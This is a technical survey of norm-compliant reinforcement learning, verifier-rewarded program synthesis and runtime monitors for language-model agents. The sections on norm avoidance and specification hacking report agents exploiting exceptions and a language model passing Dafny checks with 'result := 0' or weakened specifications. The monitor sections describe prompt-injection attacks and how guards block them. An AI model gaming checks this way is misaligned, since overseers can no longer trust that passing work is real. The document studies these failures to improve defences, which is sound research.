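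Formulas over state labels also have trouble with actions, because they can describe an action only by the labels before and after it. Felling a tree, for example, becomes "a tree here now, wood here next". Walking from a tree to a cell that already contains wood fits the same description, so a formula that forbids felling can also forbid the walk.

### Restraining bolts

A learning agent can distinguish a duty from its fallback if each has its own penalty. The technique for this is called a restraining bolt. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for an authority that observes different features of the world than the agent does. The authority attaches rewards to temporal-logic formulas over finite traces, meaning runs that end.

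Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, adapted the technique to norms. It has four steps:

1. Write each norm as a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks it.
2. Translate the formula into an automaton that reads the labels and the agent's action at each step.
3. Add the automaton's current state to the agent's own state.
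4. Subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the automaton registers a violation, then reset it.

The third step gives the agent a memory in the form of the automaton's state. Suppose the merchant must reach the market before sunset. The automaton starts tracking this obligation when the merchant is at home, stops when the merchant reaches the market, and registers a violation if the sun sets first. At dusk, a merchant who has already been to the market can be in the same cell as one who hasn't, but only the second faces a penalty. Without the automaton's state, the agent couldn't learn to distinguish these two situations.

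The original bolts rewarded compliance, which can encourage delay. An agent complies with "do not fell trees" at every step where it fells none, so it can earn more by prolonging the run. In one small example, the merchant earns 50 points for each resource it extracts and 100 for each it delivers, with a discount factor of 0.9. The reward for compliance must exceed 103.1 points per step, or the merchant will fell the tree. It must also stay below 60.0, or the merchant will linger among the bandits to collect it, so no reward meets both conditions. Penalizing violations instead gives the merchant nothing to gain by waiting.

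With restraining bolts, an exception works as a reward that cancels the penalty. The merchant loses 100 points for felling a tree but gets them back if it carries no wood. The car would need a third term, another penalty of 100 when the officer's signal is for the opposite lane. The total is wrong when two separate exceptions hold at once. If the car could also stop for a medical emergency, an emergency during a signal would give −100 + 100 + 100, and the car would earn 100 points for stopping. The engineer therefore has to make sure that exceptions don't overlap. An argumentation framework avoids this problem because a defeated norm stays defeated when a second exception attacks it.

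The case studies trained the merchant for 5,000 episodes under each set of norms:

| Norms | Penalties | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| avoid dangerous areas; unload if attacked there | 5 and 120 | unloaded in the first area, avoided the second |
| do not fell trees, unless carrying no wood | 100, cancelled by the exception | felled one tree |
| reach the market before sunset | 50 | took a shorter, less profitable route |

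The reset was essential in the first case because, without it, the merchant would have had no reason to avoid the second area after its first violation.

### Choosing the penalties

The researchers found these penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) compute the smallest penalties that enforce a given ranking of norms. They obtained 2.9 for the dangerous areas and 67.7 for the duty to unload. They prove that a policy optimal under these penalties first minimizes expected violations of the top norm, then of the next, and so on, where a violation counts for less the later it occurs.

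In one test, reaching the market before sunset ranked above avoiding danger. The merchant circled near its home until time ran out when it had only the norm against danger, but with both norms it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second. Because each norm has its own Q-values, the researchers could switch on an exception after 15 steps without retraining, and the merchant left the first tree standing and felled the second. However, computing the penalties for just two norms on this small map took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

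Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, replace this computation with a search. They train agents under 100 choices of penalties and keep the choice that best balances reward against violations. They also abandon the strict ranking, because a car that put avoiding collisions above everything else would never drive.

The method was tested on Pac-Man with PPO and deep Q-learning (DQN). One norm forbids eating ghosts, and a conflicting norm of higher priority requires Pac-Man to eat one before his score reaches 100. Each result is an average over 20 trained policies, each of which played 10,000 games.

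| Norms | Algorithm | Games where Pac-Man missed the deadline | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | PPO | 73% | 3.64 | 85% |
| eat no ghosts | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% |
| both | PPO | 3.6% | 1.03 | 82% |
| both | DQN | 41% | 0.09 | 18% |
| both, and stop for a turn after eating a ghost | PPO | 3.3% | 1.10 | 90% |

The ideal under both norms is one ghost per game, and PPO came close. With two other methods, which plan with an abstract model of the game, Pac-Man ate 0.06 and 0.19 ghosts per game under the simple ban. When the agent saw only images of the maze, it still learned the ban, but training failed for the conflicting norms.

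Restraining bolts combine temporal logic with reinforcement learning but don't use argumentation. Their theorems apply only to optimal policies, which training may not produce. The merchant's map is small enough for a model checker to compute how likely the trained policy is to violate a norm, but none of the three papers reports such a check.

### Norms as conditions on the policy

*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) makes the norm a condition that the policy has to meet, whereas a penalty only discourages violations. The formulas include probabilities, such as "with probability at least 0.5, the agent reaches the goal and avoids the pit". A model checker can compute this probability for any fixed policy. The algorithm searches for more reward only among policies that satisfy the formula. It provably reaches a local optimum,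 which may earn less than the best compliant policy.

This method combines verification and learning more closely than a restraining bolt does, but the model checker needs the transition probabilities. The method also has no way to resolve conflicts between norms. Makarova and Abbas describe a home-care robot that should give medication after breakfast except on fasting days. Someone has to work out how such exceptions interact before writing the formula, and could use argumentation to do so.

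### Building a shield from the accepted norms

None of these systems goes all the way from arguments to a shield. Neufeld and colleagues came closest. They intended their formulas for a shield, but the software they needed was unfinished, so they picked out the best compliant routes by hand. The following procedure is therefore a construction from existing parts, not a published system:

1. For every combination of labels, compute the grounded extension and record which norms it contains.
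2. Attach the label "violation" to every action that breaks one of the recorded norms.
3. Build a shield that keeps the agent from ever reaching a "violation", in the same way as for a crash.

If the arguments leave a norm undecided, a cautious designer would treat it as in force, the opposite of π-NoCCHIO's default.

Unlike the supervisor, this shield would look ahead. Suppose the car is at a junction where it can take either a detour or the one-way street that leads only to a private road. An invitation permits the car to enter the private road, unless the invitation has expired.

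| Invitation | Actions in the street | Turning into the street |
|---|---|---|
| none | driving on and reversing both break a norm | blocked |
| valid throughout the trip | driving on is permitted | allowed |
| valid now, but may expire on the way | driving on may break a norm, and reversing does | blocked |

In the last row, the car has a valid invitation and would not break a norm by turning. The shield blocks the turn because the exception may stop applying before the car gets through. The model therefore has to include how the facts that each exception depends on can change, as well as how the car moves.

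The construction has the same difficulty with fallback duties. If every route breaks some norm, the shield removes every state, much as the formula kept the merchant at home. The designer would then have to accept a limited probability of violations or let a supervisor choose the lesser evil.

### When the labels are wrong

All these methods assume correct labels. Even in the image-based Pac-Man tests, the automata received their labels from the game itself. Neufeld and colleagues warn that wrong labels would cause undeserved or missing penalties, slow down training and make the policy worse. Using the smallest sufficient penalties leaves almost no margin for such errors. The computed penalty for felling a tree is 88.1 points. If a camera missed one felled tree in ten, the average penalty would fall to 79.3, and the agent could again gain more reward by felling trees.

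For a finished agent with a shield, the effect of wrong labels has a simple upper bound. Suppose the agent fails with probability at most d over T steps when all labels are right, and the probability of a wrong label at any given step is at most e. Imagine a second copy of the agent that has the same luck but perfect labels. The two behave identically until the first wrong label. If the real agent fails, then either a wrong label has occurred or the copy fails too. The probability of at least one wrong label is at most the sum over all steps, Te, and the copy fails with probability at most d. Therefore

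P(failure) ≤ d + Te.

With d = 0.01, e = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11, eleven times the risk that the shield's proof allows. This bound holds even if the errors aren't independent. If they are, it falls only to about 0.105.

The error rate e covers all the labels together. If each of ten labels is wrong once in 10,000 steps, e can reach 0.001, and the bound becomes 1.01, which guarantees nothing. Lowering the bound to 0.02 requires at most one error per 100,000 steps across all the labels. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent test steps without an error.

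The bound is pessimistic because it counts every wrong label as a failure. If engineers could show that at most one in ten runs with a wrong label ends in failure, the second term would shrink from 0.1 to 0.01. They could also tune the labels to err on the safe side, but each further level of exceptions reverses which error is the safe one. If the car misses the officer's signal, it needlessly obeys the prohibition on stopping, but if it sees the signal and misses that it is for the opposite lane, it stops illegally.

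The error rate must also hold in every situation the trained agent encounters. Delgrange argues that a learned model needs continual recalibration because a changing policy can leave the region the data covered. An error rate measured on test drives needs recalibration for the same reason.

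## Agents that satisfy the rules and defeat their purpose

An agent can fail its designers even when every label is right, because training searches for whatever behaviour scores best under the check. If some unwanted behaviour passes the check and earns more reward, a good enough learner will find it. A shield does not prevent this, because it blocks only behaviour that violates a rule. Agents trained on norms have exploited exceptions, and language models trained on a program verifier's verdicts have exploited weak specifications.

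### Creating an exception in order to use it

In one version of Alcaraz's taxi test, the trained taxi delayed its pickup until evening, when the exception for late taxis let it speed without a violation. Waiting carried no penalty in this version. Judging by the scores, the trip with the passenger took nine steps, and the taxi lost 0.5 points per step at high speed instead of 1, so waiting gained it only 4.5 points out of 140.5.

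In Alcaraz's second example, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, but he may eat an orange ghost to protect himself if he is next to it. He then gains points by seeking out orange ghosts and eating them.

*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "norm avoidance" for an agent following the formal rules of a norm but getting around its purpose through a loophole. People do this too. For example, dog adoptions rose during the COVID-19 lockdowns, partly because dog owners could still go out for walks. Someone who already had a dog did nothing wrong by walking it, so whether a walk is avoidance depends on how the person came to qualify for the exception.

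The definition therefore needs a broader notion than violation. Non-compliance means doing what a norm prohibits, or not doing what it requires, even if an exception applies. Speeding while late is non-compliance but not a violation. In Alcaraz's definition, non-compliance with a defeated norm is avoidance unless the agent has an excuse. There are two:

- Something other than the agent defeated the norm, and no compliant path leads to the agent's goal.
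- The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

The thesis's wording actually requires both conditions at once, but its test cases make sense only if either one is enough.

The agent learns another set of Q-values to determine whether it is responsible when the norm is defeated. These values range from −1, if it expects the norm to be defeated, to 0, if it doesn't. The agent is responsible if it takes an action when another available action has a higher value. Suppose it is noon and the taxi can finish its trip before evening. Driving off has a value of 0 and waiting has a value of −1, so a taxi that waits is responsible. If traffic will make the taxi late whatever it does, every action has a value of −1 and the taxi is not responsible. The system stores the result for the rest of the run.

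These values record the worst signal along a path, not the sum. A norm that stays defeated produces a signal of −1 at every step, so a sum would make the agent appear responsible just for taking a longer route. But the definition has no threshold, so a taxi that chooses a route with an 11% chance of delay over one with a 10% chance counts as responsible if it ends up late.

### Three remedies and six test cases

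Alcaraz's remedies add criteria to the agent's lexicographic selection. "Culpable non-compliance" here means non-compliance with a norm for whose defeat the agent is responsible.

| Method | Criteria, most important first |
|---|---|
| Lex | violations, culpable non-compliance, reward |
| Lex-C | violations, culpable non-compliance, goals reached, all non-compliance, reward |
| Lex-O | the same as Lex-C, but with an excuse for some culpable non-compliance |

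The six test cases vary who defeats the norm, whether a compliant alternative exists, and whether the agent has a second goal that involves defeating the norm. The last three columns show whether each method produces the intended behaviour.

| Case | Situation | Intended behaviour | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A car may drive on the pavement only if the road is blocked. It is blocked, and there is no other route. | drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes |
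| 2 | The road is blocked, but there is a longer route. | take the longer route | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | An agent may buy energy from the national grid only if it got too little from a shared pool. It could take too little on purpose. | take the full amount and buy nothing | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | The energy rule applies, but taking less also leaves more for the neighbours, which is a second goal. | share, then buy | no | no | yes |
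| 5 | A tram may speed only when late. It could wait for more passengers and then speed. | leave on time | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | The tram rule applies, but the stop is busy, and serving the extra passengers is a second goal. | wait, keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | yes | yes | yes |

An agent that only maximized reward behaved as intended in case 1 alone.

Lex fails in case 2 because the obstacle, not the car, defeated the norm against driving on the pavement. Driving there is then neither a violation nor culpable, so the car takes the shorter route, which earns more reward. Lex-C also counts non-compliance that isn't the agent's fault, so the car takes the longer route. Lex-C ranks reaching the goal above avoiding this kind of non-compliance, so in case 1 the car still drives on the pavement instead of staying where it is.

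In case 4, the agent defeats the norm by sharing energy. Lex-C treats any later purchase as culpable, so the agent shares but doesn't buy. Lex-O excuses the purchase if the agent defeated the norm while taking the best path to one of its goals, and that path involved no violations or culpable non-compliance. Alcaraz accepts that designers may disagree about this case, and suggests Lex-C for those who think the agent should not buy.

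The excuse in Lex-O depends on which goals the designer lists, not on why the agent pursued them, so a goal that happens to trigger a useful exception can become a new loophole. Lex is easier to apply because it needs no list of goals.

All six cases are tiny environments without chance events. All three methods rank preventing avoidance below preventing violations, so when outcomes are uncertain, a small difference in violation risk can override the protection against avoidance. The same problem led Neufeld and colleagues to abandon strict rankings. The methods also miss collusion in which two agents defeat each other's norms, because neither agent is responsible for the defeat of its own. Alcaraz concludes that no existing method rules out norm avoidance.

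### Training on a verifier's verdicts

A program verifier seems much harder to game than a set of norms with exceptions. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, specifications consist of preconditions, which describe the inputs a program accepts, and postconditions, which describe what must be true of the output. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets its postconditions for every accepted input.

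Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, used Dafny to train a language model with 7 billion parameters:

1. The model receives a programming task in English and a formal specification. It writes a program, along with any hints the verifier needs for the proof.
2. The program earns 1 if it verifies, 0.1 if it only compiles, and 0 otherwise. Changing the specification or switching off the verifier also earns 0.
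3. The model writes eight answers to each task. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

This needs no human graders and no learned reward model. On 265 tasks held out from training, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Between 53% and 58% of the answers must have passed verification at the peak, since a program that only compiles earns 0.1.

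Tan then read the answers to the five held-out tasks that the system had logged. In one, a puzzle called Cowbell Packing, the postcondition required only that the result be at least zero. The model's entire program was

result := 0;

The cowbell program passes verification but doesn't solve the puzzle. In another task, about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan calls both behaviours specification hacking, but the farm program, unlike the cowbell one, gives the right answer. The problem there is that the model earned full reward without working out the calculation.

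Five tasks are too few to estimate how common the hacking was. The logged answers also became short and repetitive over training, which is consistent with hacking.

### What filtering the tasks changed

Tan next had another language model grade the tasks in a larger collection for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the English description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Of the 2,334 tasks, 1,149 passed. Among the 677 from the same source as the original training tasks, only 196 passed. Some rejected tasks were merely too easy, so the rejection rate does not measure how many specifications were faulty.

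| Training run | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| original tasks, one attempt, average reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| filtered tasks, one attempt, average reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| filtered tasks, up to four attempts, share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The filtered tasks were also harder and used a different answer format, so the drop from 53.9% to 9.7% doesn't measure the share of hacked answers. In the last run, the model received the verifier's error messages between attempts. Tan also switched to a 30-billion-parameter model and changed the reward, so the improvement can't be credited to the messages. In the logged validation runs, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first attempt.

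Filtering made the reward more honest but gave the model less to learn from. If all eight answers to a task earn the same reward, the group has no better or worse answers to compare. With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is 99% at p = 0.5 but only 8% at p = 0.01. Many of the easy successes had come from tasks with weak specifications.

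### When the model writes the specification

A model has a stronger incentive to pass verification without serving its purpose when it also writes the specification. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models finished programs and trained them to add specifications that the verifier could prove. The easiest specification to prove is "ensures true", which every program satisfies. When the verifier's verdict was the main reward, the share of specifications that verified rose, but the share at least as strong as a reference specification kept falling. The models had learned to leave out clauses that the verifier might fail to prove.

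A reward added later went to specifications that matched or beat the reference. To earn it, a specification has to accept every input that the reference accepts, and its postcondition has to imply the reference's. This reward stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the share of specifications that verified.

### Are better specifications enough?

In Cowbell Packing, the verifier worked, but the specification was incomplete. An engineer can add the missing requirement, and every correct program will still pass.

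The taxi is harder to fix. Deleting the exception for late taxis would penalize taxis that traffic has delayed. A taxi that is late because of traffic and one that is late because it waited can be in the same state, with the same labels, so no condition on the current state can separate them. Even the whole run may not be enough to separate right from wrong behavior. In cases 1 and 2, the car meets an obstacle and can drive on the pavement in exactly the same way, which is wrong in case 2 only because another route was available. A formula can capture the difference if someone adds a label such as "another route exists", but every exception would need its own version of that label.

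Better specifications have clearly helped with programs, but a learner stops improving once it meets the standard its reward uses. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches a list for a name and returns true or false. The reference specification states that if the result is true, the name is in the list. It puts no condition on false, so a program that always returned false would satisfy it. A model trained with a reward like Yan and colleagues' added a condition for false, but only for the first item in the list. This was already stronger than the reference, so the model got full reward, and covering the other items would not have increased it.

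### Testing the specification itself

Huang and colleagues replace the reference with tests that a good specification should fail. They run the program on various inputs, change the outputs to wrong ones, and count how many of the wrong outputs the specification rejects. Take a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty:

| Input | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
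|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 14 | accepted | rejected |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 100 | accepted | rejected |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 3 | rejected | rejected |
| empty list | 99 | accepted | accepted |

The weak specification has the precondition that the list is non-empty, and it requires the result to be at least as large as every number in the list. The stronger one drops the precondition and also requires the result to be in the list when the list is non-empty. They score 1/4 and 3/4, so the model is rewarded for improving the specification until it also covers the empty list. In the search example, this method led to a specification that rejected all eight wrong outputs. The reference specification rejected two, and the specification from the model that only had to beat the reference rejected five.

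The overall gains were smaller. With eight attempts per program, the share of wrong outputs that a 7-billion-parameter model rejected rose from 21% to 27%. Training against references instead lowered the share to 20%.

A learner can exploit these tests as well, because a specification that rejects everything also rejects every wrong output. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for passing the verifier, a smaller model's specifications rejected 29% of wrong outputs, up from 22%, but fewer of the specifications verified than before reinforcement learning. Training needs both the verifier and the tests, since the verifier penalizes specifications that are too strict for the program and the tests penalize those that are too loose.

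Another check alters a line of the program, rather than its output, and reruns the verifier. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may be too weak to detect the change. *MutDafny* (2025) applied this check to 794 Dafny programs, whose specifications detected 82% of the changes on average. An undetected change doesn't prove that a specification is weak, because some changes don't affect what the program does. Of 284 undetected changes the researchers examined, 77 pointed to real weaknesses, 157 had no effect on behaviour, and 50 were inconclusive.

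The result also depends on which changes the tester tries. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) compared changes made by fixed rules with changes written by a language model. In some settings, about a fifth of the specifications that passed one kind of test failed the other.

A single score also doesn't show what to repair. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a verified specification for a program that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters alone. The postcondition has to be stricter, because it would let "a" become "Q", and the precondition has to be looser, because it excludes "+", which the program handles correctly.

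All of these checks compare a specification with an existing program. If a taxi company's fare program overcharges, a specification that describes the overcharge exactly will pass them all, so someone who knows the correct fare still has to read the specification. Norms have no existing program to compare against. The closest equivalent is a set of situations like Alcaraz's six, where people have decided in advance what the agent should do. Designers can test a new exception on these situations before training.

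## Checking the actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools, such as programs that read files, send email or make payments. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning. Engineers cannot certify the whole agent, because nobody has a model of everything it might do or of how the websites and people it deals with will respond. But the agent has to request each action through a tool call, a structured message such as "pay Ana 100 dollars", so engineers can check the action before it takes effect.

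Most systems of this kind combine temporal logic or program verification with an agent that somebody else trained. They neither change the training nor use argumentation.

### From a tool call to a verdict

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such checks. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response. One of their rules covers money transfers. Suppose a user asks the agent to send 100 dollars to Bob:

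1. The agent writes the tool call, and the monitor intercepts it before it runs.
2. A short program turns the call into a fact, namely whether Bob is a verified family member.
3. The monitor evaluates the rule, which requires confirmation for transfers to anyone outside the family.
4. If Bob is family, the transfer runs. Otherwise, the monitor pauses the agent and asks the user.

Other rules can end the task, run a preset action instead, or make the language model reconsider.

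The transfer rule needs only the current call, whereas "no payment before identity is confirmed" depends on what happened earlier. In temporal logic, it becomes

□ ∀c ( pay(c) → ◆ confirmed(c) )

Here ◆ means "at some earlier point", so the formula states that every payment to a customer c follows a confirmation of that same customer's identity. To enforce it, the monitor keeps a list of confirmed customers:

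| Step | Proposed call | Confirmed so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay Ana | nobody | blocked |
| 2 | check Ben's identity | nobody | allowed, and the check succeeds |
| 3 | pay Ana | Ben | blocked |
| 4 | check Ana's identity | Ben | allowed, but the check fails |
| 5 | pay Ana | Ben | blocked |
| 6 | check Ana's identity | Ben | allowed, and the check succeeds |
| 7 | pay Ana | Ben and Ana | allowed |

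Without the variable c, Ben's confirmation would have released Ana's payment at step 3. Step 5 shows that the monitor has to read the result of the identity check, not just record that the agent ran one.

The monitor can enforce this rule without predicting anything, because the agent can always comply by not paying. If the monitor's facts are correct, the agent cannot break the rule. But an agent that never pays anyone also complies, and a blocked agent may try the same call again.

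*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) addresses this by adding duties, such as "the requested booking must eventually succeed". The system translates a company manual into temporal logic and then into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines the results. Like a classical shield, it marks every call that breaks a rule or makes a later violation unavoidable. It also marks the calls that bring the agent closer to fulfilling a duty.

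When MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the rule and suggests what the agent should do first. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is unfulfilled, until the agent reaches a preset number of calls. A separate solver checks rules whose details temporal logic handles poorly, such as one that allows business class only for urgent trips with no economy seat available.

### Violations, lost tasks and delay

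Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, such as copying sensitive files, and it wrote code for 422 of them. Hand-written AgentSpec rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 were in two categories where the code did not contain the requested fault. Without those, the rules caught 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. Human reviewers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

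On a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds, while a whole task took 10 to 25 seconds. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in each benchmark, which is easier than anticipating risks nobody has listed.

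In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a requested policy, such as "no email to addresses outside the company", into a Python function with preconditions and postconditions. The system tests the function, then uses a verifier to prove that it meets these conditions. The function then allows or blocks each of the agent's actions.

VeriGuard was tested against attacks that plant malicious instructions in an agent's prompt, memory or tool results. About 50% to 64% of attacks succeeded without a defence, depending on the model, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agents completed. The "LLM judge" is a language model that receives the same information and decides directly whether an action complies.

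| Model | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, LLM judge | Attack, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.7 | 42.1 | 40.2 | 63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1 | 43.1 | 44.6 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 68.3 | 85.1 |

The judge also stopped every attack, so VeriGuard's advantage was that agents finished more of their work. The experiment does not show that the proofs made the agents safer, because when the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the verifier.

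Security and task completion also depend on how the system responds to a violation. Ending the task stopped every attack but left no tasks completed. Telling the agent about the violation and asking for a new plan preserved 62.1% of tasks, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded. When the system also blocked the offending tool call, it stopped all attacks and preserved 63.3% of tasks.

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) weights its rules instead of enforcing them strictly, so it can allow an action that violates one. GPT-4o extracts temporal-logic rules from policy documents, and training gives each rule a weight because some extracted rules are wrong or unimportant. Suppose a rule with weight 2 forbids deleting a record without approval, and a rule with weight 3 requires deletion when a customer asks. If a customer asks and nobody has approved, the weights favour deletion.

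On recorded runs of web agents, ShieldAgent judged 90% to 92% of cases correctly and raised false alarms on 4% to 6% of safe ones. It took more than 30 seconds per case, which is slow for a check on a live agent. When it gave feedback to a working agent, the share of completed tasks that followed policy rose from 23% to 51% on the software platform GitLab and from 68% to 81% on a map service.

Anand and colleagues compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, Progent and DynaGuard. Progent uses a language model to write rules during the task, and DynaGuard uses one to judge each call. The table shows results for the open-weight model Gemma 4 on two sets of tasks. A task counts as a success only if all five attempts succeed, so an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent attempts would score 59%.

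| Guard | Operations | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51% | 16% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 19% |
| Progent | 47% | 21% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 19% |
| MENTOR | 72% | 40% |

With about 50 tasks in each set, the standard errors are five to seven points, so MENTOR's lead over AgentSpec in operations is uncertain. The researchers wrote AgentSpec's rules with MENTOR's translation method, which suggests the difference in retail comes largely from the guidance. Under the other guards, agents often repeated the same blocked call.

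Llama 3.1, a weaker model, sometimes could not use written advice. For such models, MENTOR can intervene while the model is writing a tool call. It blocks continuations that lead only to forbidden tools by setting their probability to zero, and it raises the probability of useful ones. This increased Llama's scores from roughly 5–20% to 30–60%. The added delay was negligible, and interpreting the text in a task cost at most 1.2 US cents.

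### Predicting a violation

A monitor that checks one call at a time may intervene too late. One alternative is to check the agent's whole plan before it starts. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes CaMeLoT, which turns a plan into a state machine and checks temporal rules against it. This check works only to the extent that the agent follows its plan and the plan anticipates what happens.

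*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain from recordings of the agent. An expert chooses a few labels, such as "stove on" and "in the kitchen", and the system counts how often the agent moves from one combination of labels to another. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability that the agent will stay safe from each combination, and the monitor intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold.

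Suppose a household robot must not leave a lit stove unattended for too long, and the recordings give these probabilities for each step:

| Current state | What happens next |
|---|---|
| in the kitchen, stove on | stays 60%, leaves 10%, turns the stove off 30% |
| outside, stove on | stays out 30%, returns 50%, exceeds the time limit 20% |

Let x be the probability of an eventual violation when the robot is in the kitchen, and y the probability when it is outside. If turning the stove off ends the danger, then x = 0.6x + 0.1y and y = 0.3y + 0.5x + 0.2. The solution is x ≈ 0.09 and y ≈ 0.35. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor doesn't intervene while the robot is in the kitchen, where the probability of staying safe is 0.91. It intervenes as soon as the robot walks out, because the probability of staying safe falls to 0.65.

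The researchers tested this with a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini:

| Response to predicted danger | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the robot | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the robot | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop the robot | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn the language model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the robot made it safe mainly by preventing it from doing its tasks. A warning preserved most of the completed tasks but left about one run in seven unsafe. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds because the system computes the probabilities in advance.

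ProbGuard was also tested on a driving system that does not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned of every violation and gave no false alarms, but the warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds before the violation. At 0.5, it raised an alarm on 75% of safe drives.

ProbGuard includes a theorem on how many recordings are needed for the learned probabilities to be reliable. Under the stronger version of the guarantee, the household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000 recordings for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence. The experiments used 30 per task, so the guarantee does not apply to them. The theorem also assumes that the chosen labels capture everything that affects what the agent does next. The recordings show an agent without a monitor, so they may not predict how it behaves after a warning.

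### Arguments built by language models

The monitors above need rules that are already consistent. When a policy has exceptions or the evidence conflicts, a language model can extract arguments from text, and a formal method can then determine which to accept. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) recommends this division of labour, but warns that any formal guarantee depends on extracting the arguments accurately and completely.

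Suppose an agent has to decide whether to pay an invoice. A language model reads the correspondence and extracts three arguments:

- A: The contract requires payment within 30 days.
- B: The goods arrived damaged, so the company should withhold payment.
- C: The supplier has replaced the goods.

C attacks B, and B attacks A, so the grounded extension is {A, C} and the agent pays. If the supplier had only promised to replace the goods and the model had misread the email, the payment would be wrong even though the calculation was correct.

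Moraitis, Spanoudakis and Kakas (2026), in *rAIson*, describe a platform that gets the arguments from an expert instead. The expert answers questions in ordinary language, and the platform translates the answers into rules for an argumentation program called Gorgias. In their example, an agent negotiates a salary:

1. If the offer is close to the expected salary, there is an argument for refusing it and one for accepting it.
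2. By default, the argument for refusing is stronger.
3. If planned raises will bring the salary well above the expected level within two years, the argument for accepting is stronger.
4. Where both preferences apply, the second takes priority.

An agent with a salary offer close to the expected salary and a good plan for raises therefore accepts, and the platform can show which rules led to that decision. Moraitis and colleagues claim "absolute reliability" for the reasoning, but that does not extend to the inputs. In the platform's basic mode, "the offered salary is close to the expected salary" is a single true-or-false statement, and something outside the argumentation program has to determine which it is. In the advanced mode, a technical expert can define "close" with a formula.

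The platform, developed by the start-up Argument Theory, handles several dozen options and several hundred rules, but the paper reports no benchmark results. Of the systems in this section, it is the closest to a commercial product. In May 2026 it was in open beta testing, and the company planned to sell access through Amazon's online marketplace within months. AgentSpec and ProbGuard are open-source research software.

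Another approach has language models argue with one another about questions that have no answer key. In the system of Giovannelli and Kent, called CHAL, each agent keeps a graph of its claims and the evidence and assumptions behind them. No claim can have a higher strength than its weakest support, so a successful attack on one assumption can weaken everything built on it. The strength of the agent's overall thesis is

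average strength of its n claims × n / (n + 1).

If an agent's claims have strengths 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, its thesis strength is their average, 0.7, multiplied by 3/4, which gives 0.525. Withdrawing the weakest claim raises it to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. The system shows the agent these calculations to guide its next revision. But for the same average strength, more claims give a higher score, so a single certain claim scores only 0.5, even if it would settle the matter, while ten claims of strength 0.6 score 0.545.

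In experiments that varied one setting at a time, the values given to the adjudicator (the model that judges the exchanges) determined the overall direction of the debate. Including agents with different views of what counts as knowledge refined the beliefs of all participants. Neither result shows that the final beliefs were more accurate. A company that used such a debate to approve an agent's actions would have to choose the adjudicator's values first, much as Jiminy's designers had to rank legality above health.

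### The unproved translation

Where a language model turns ordinary text into rules and facts, nobody has proved that the translation is right.

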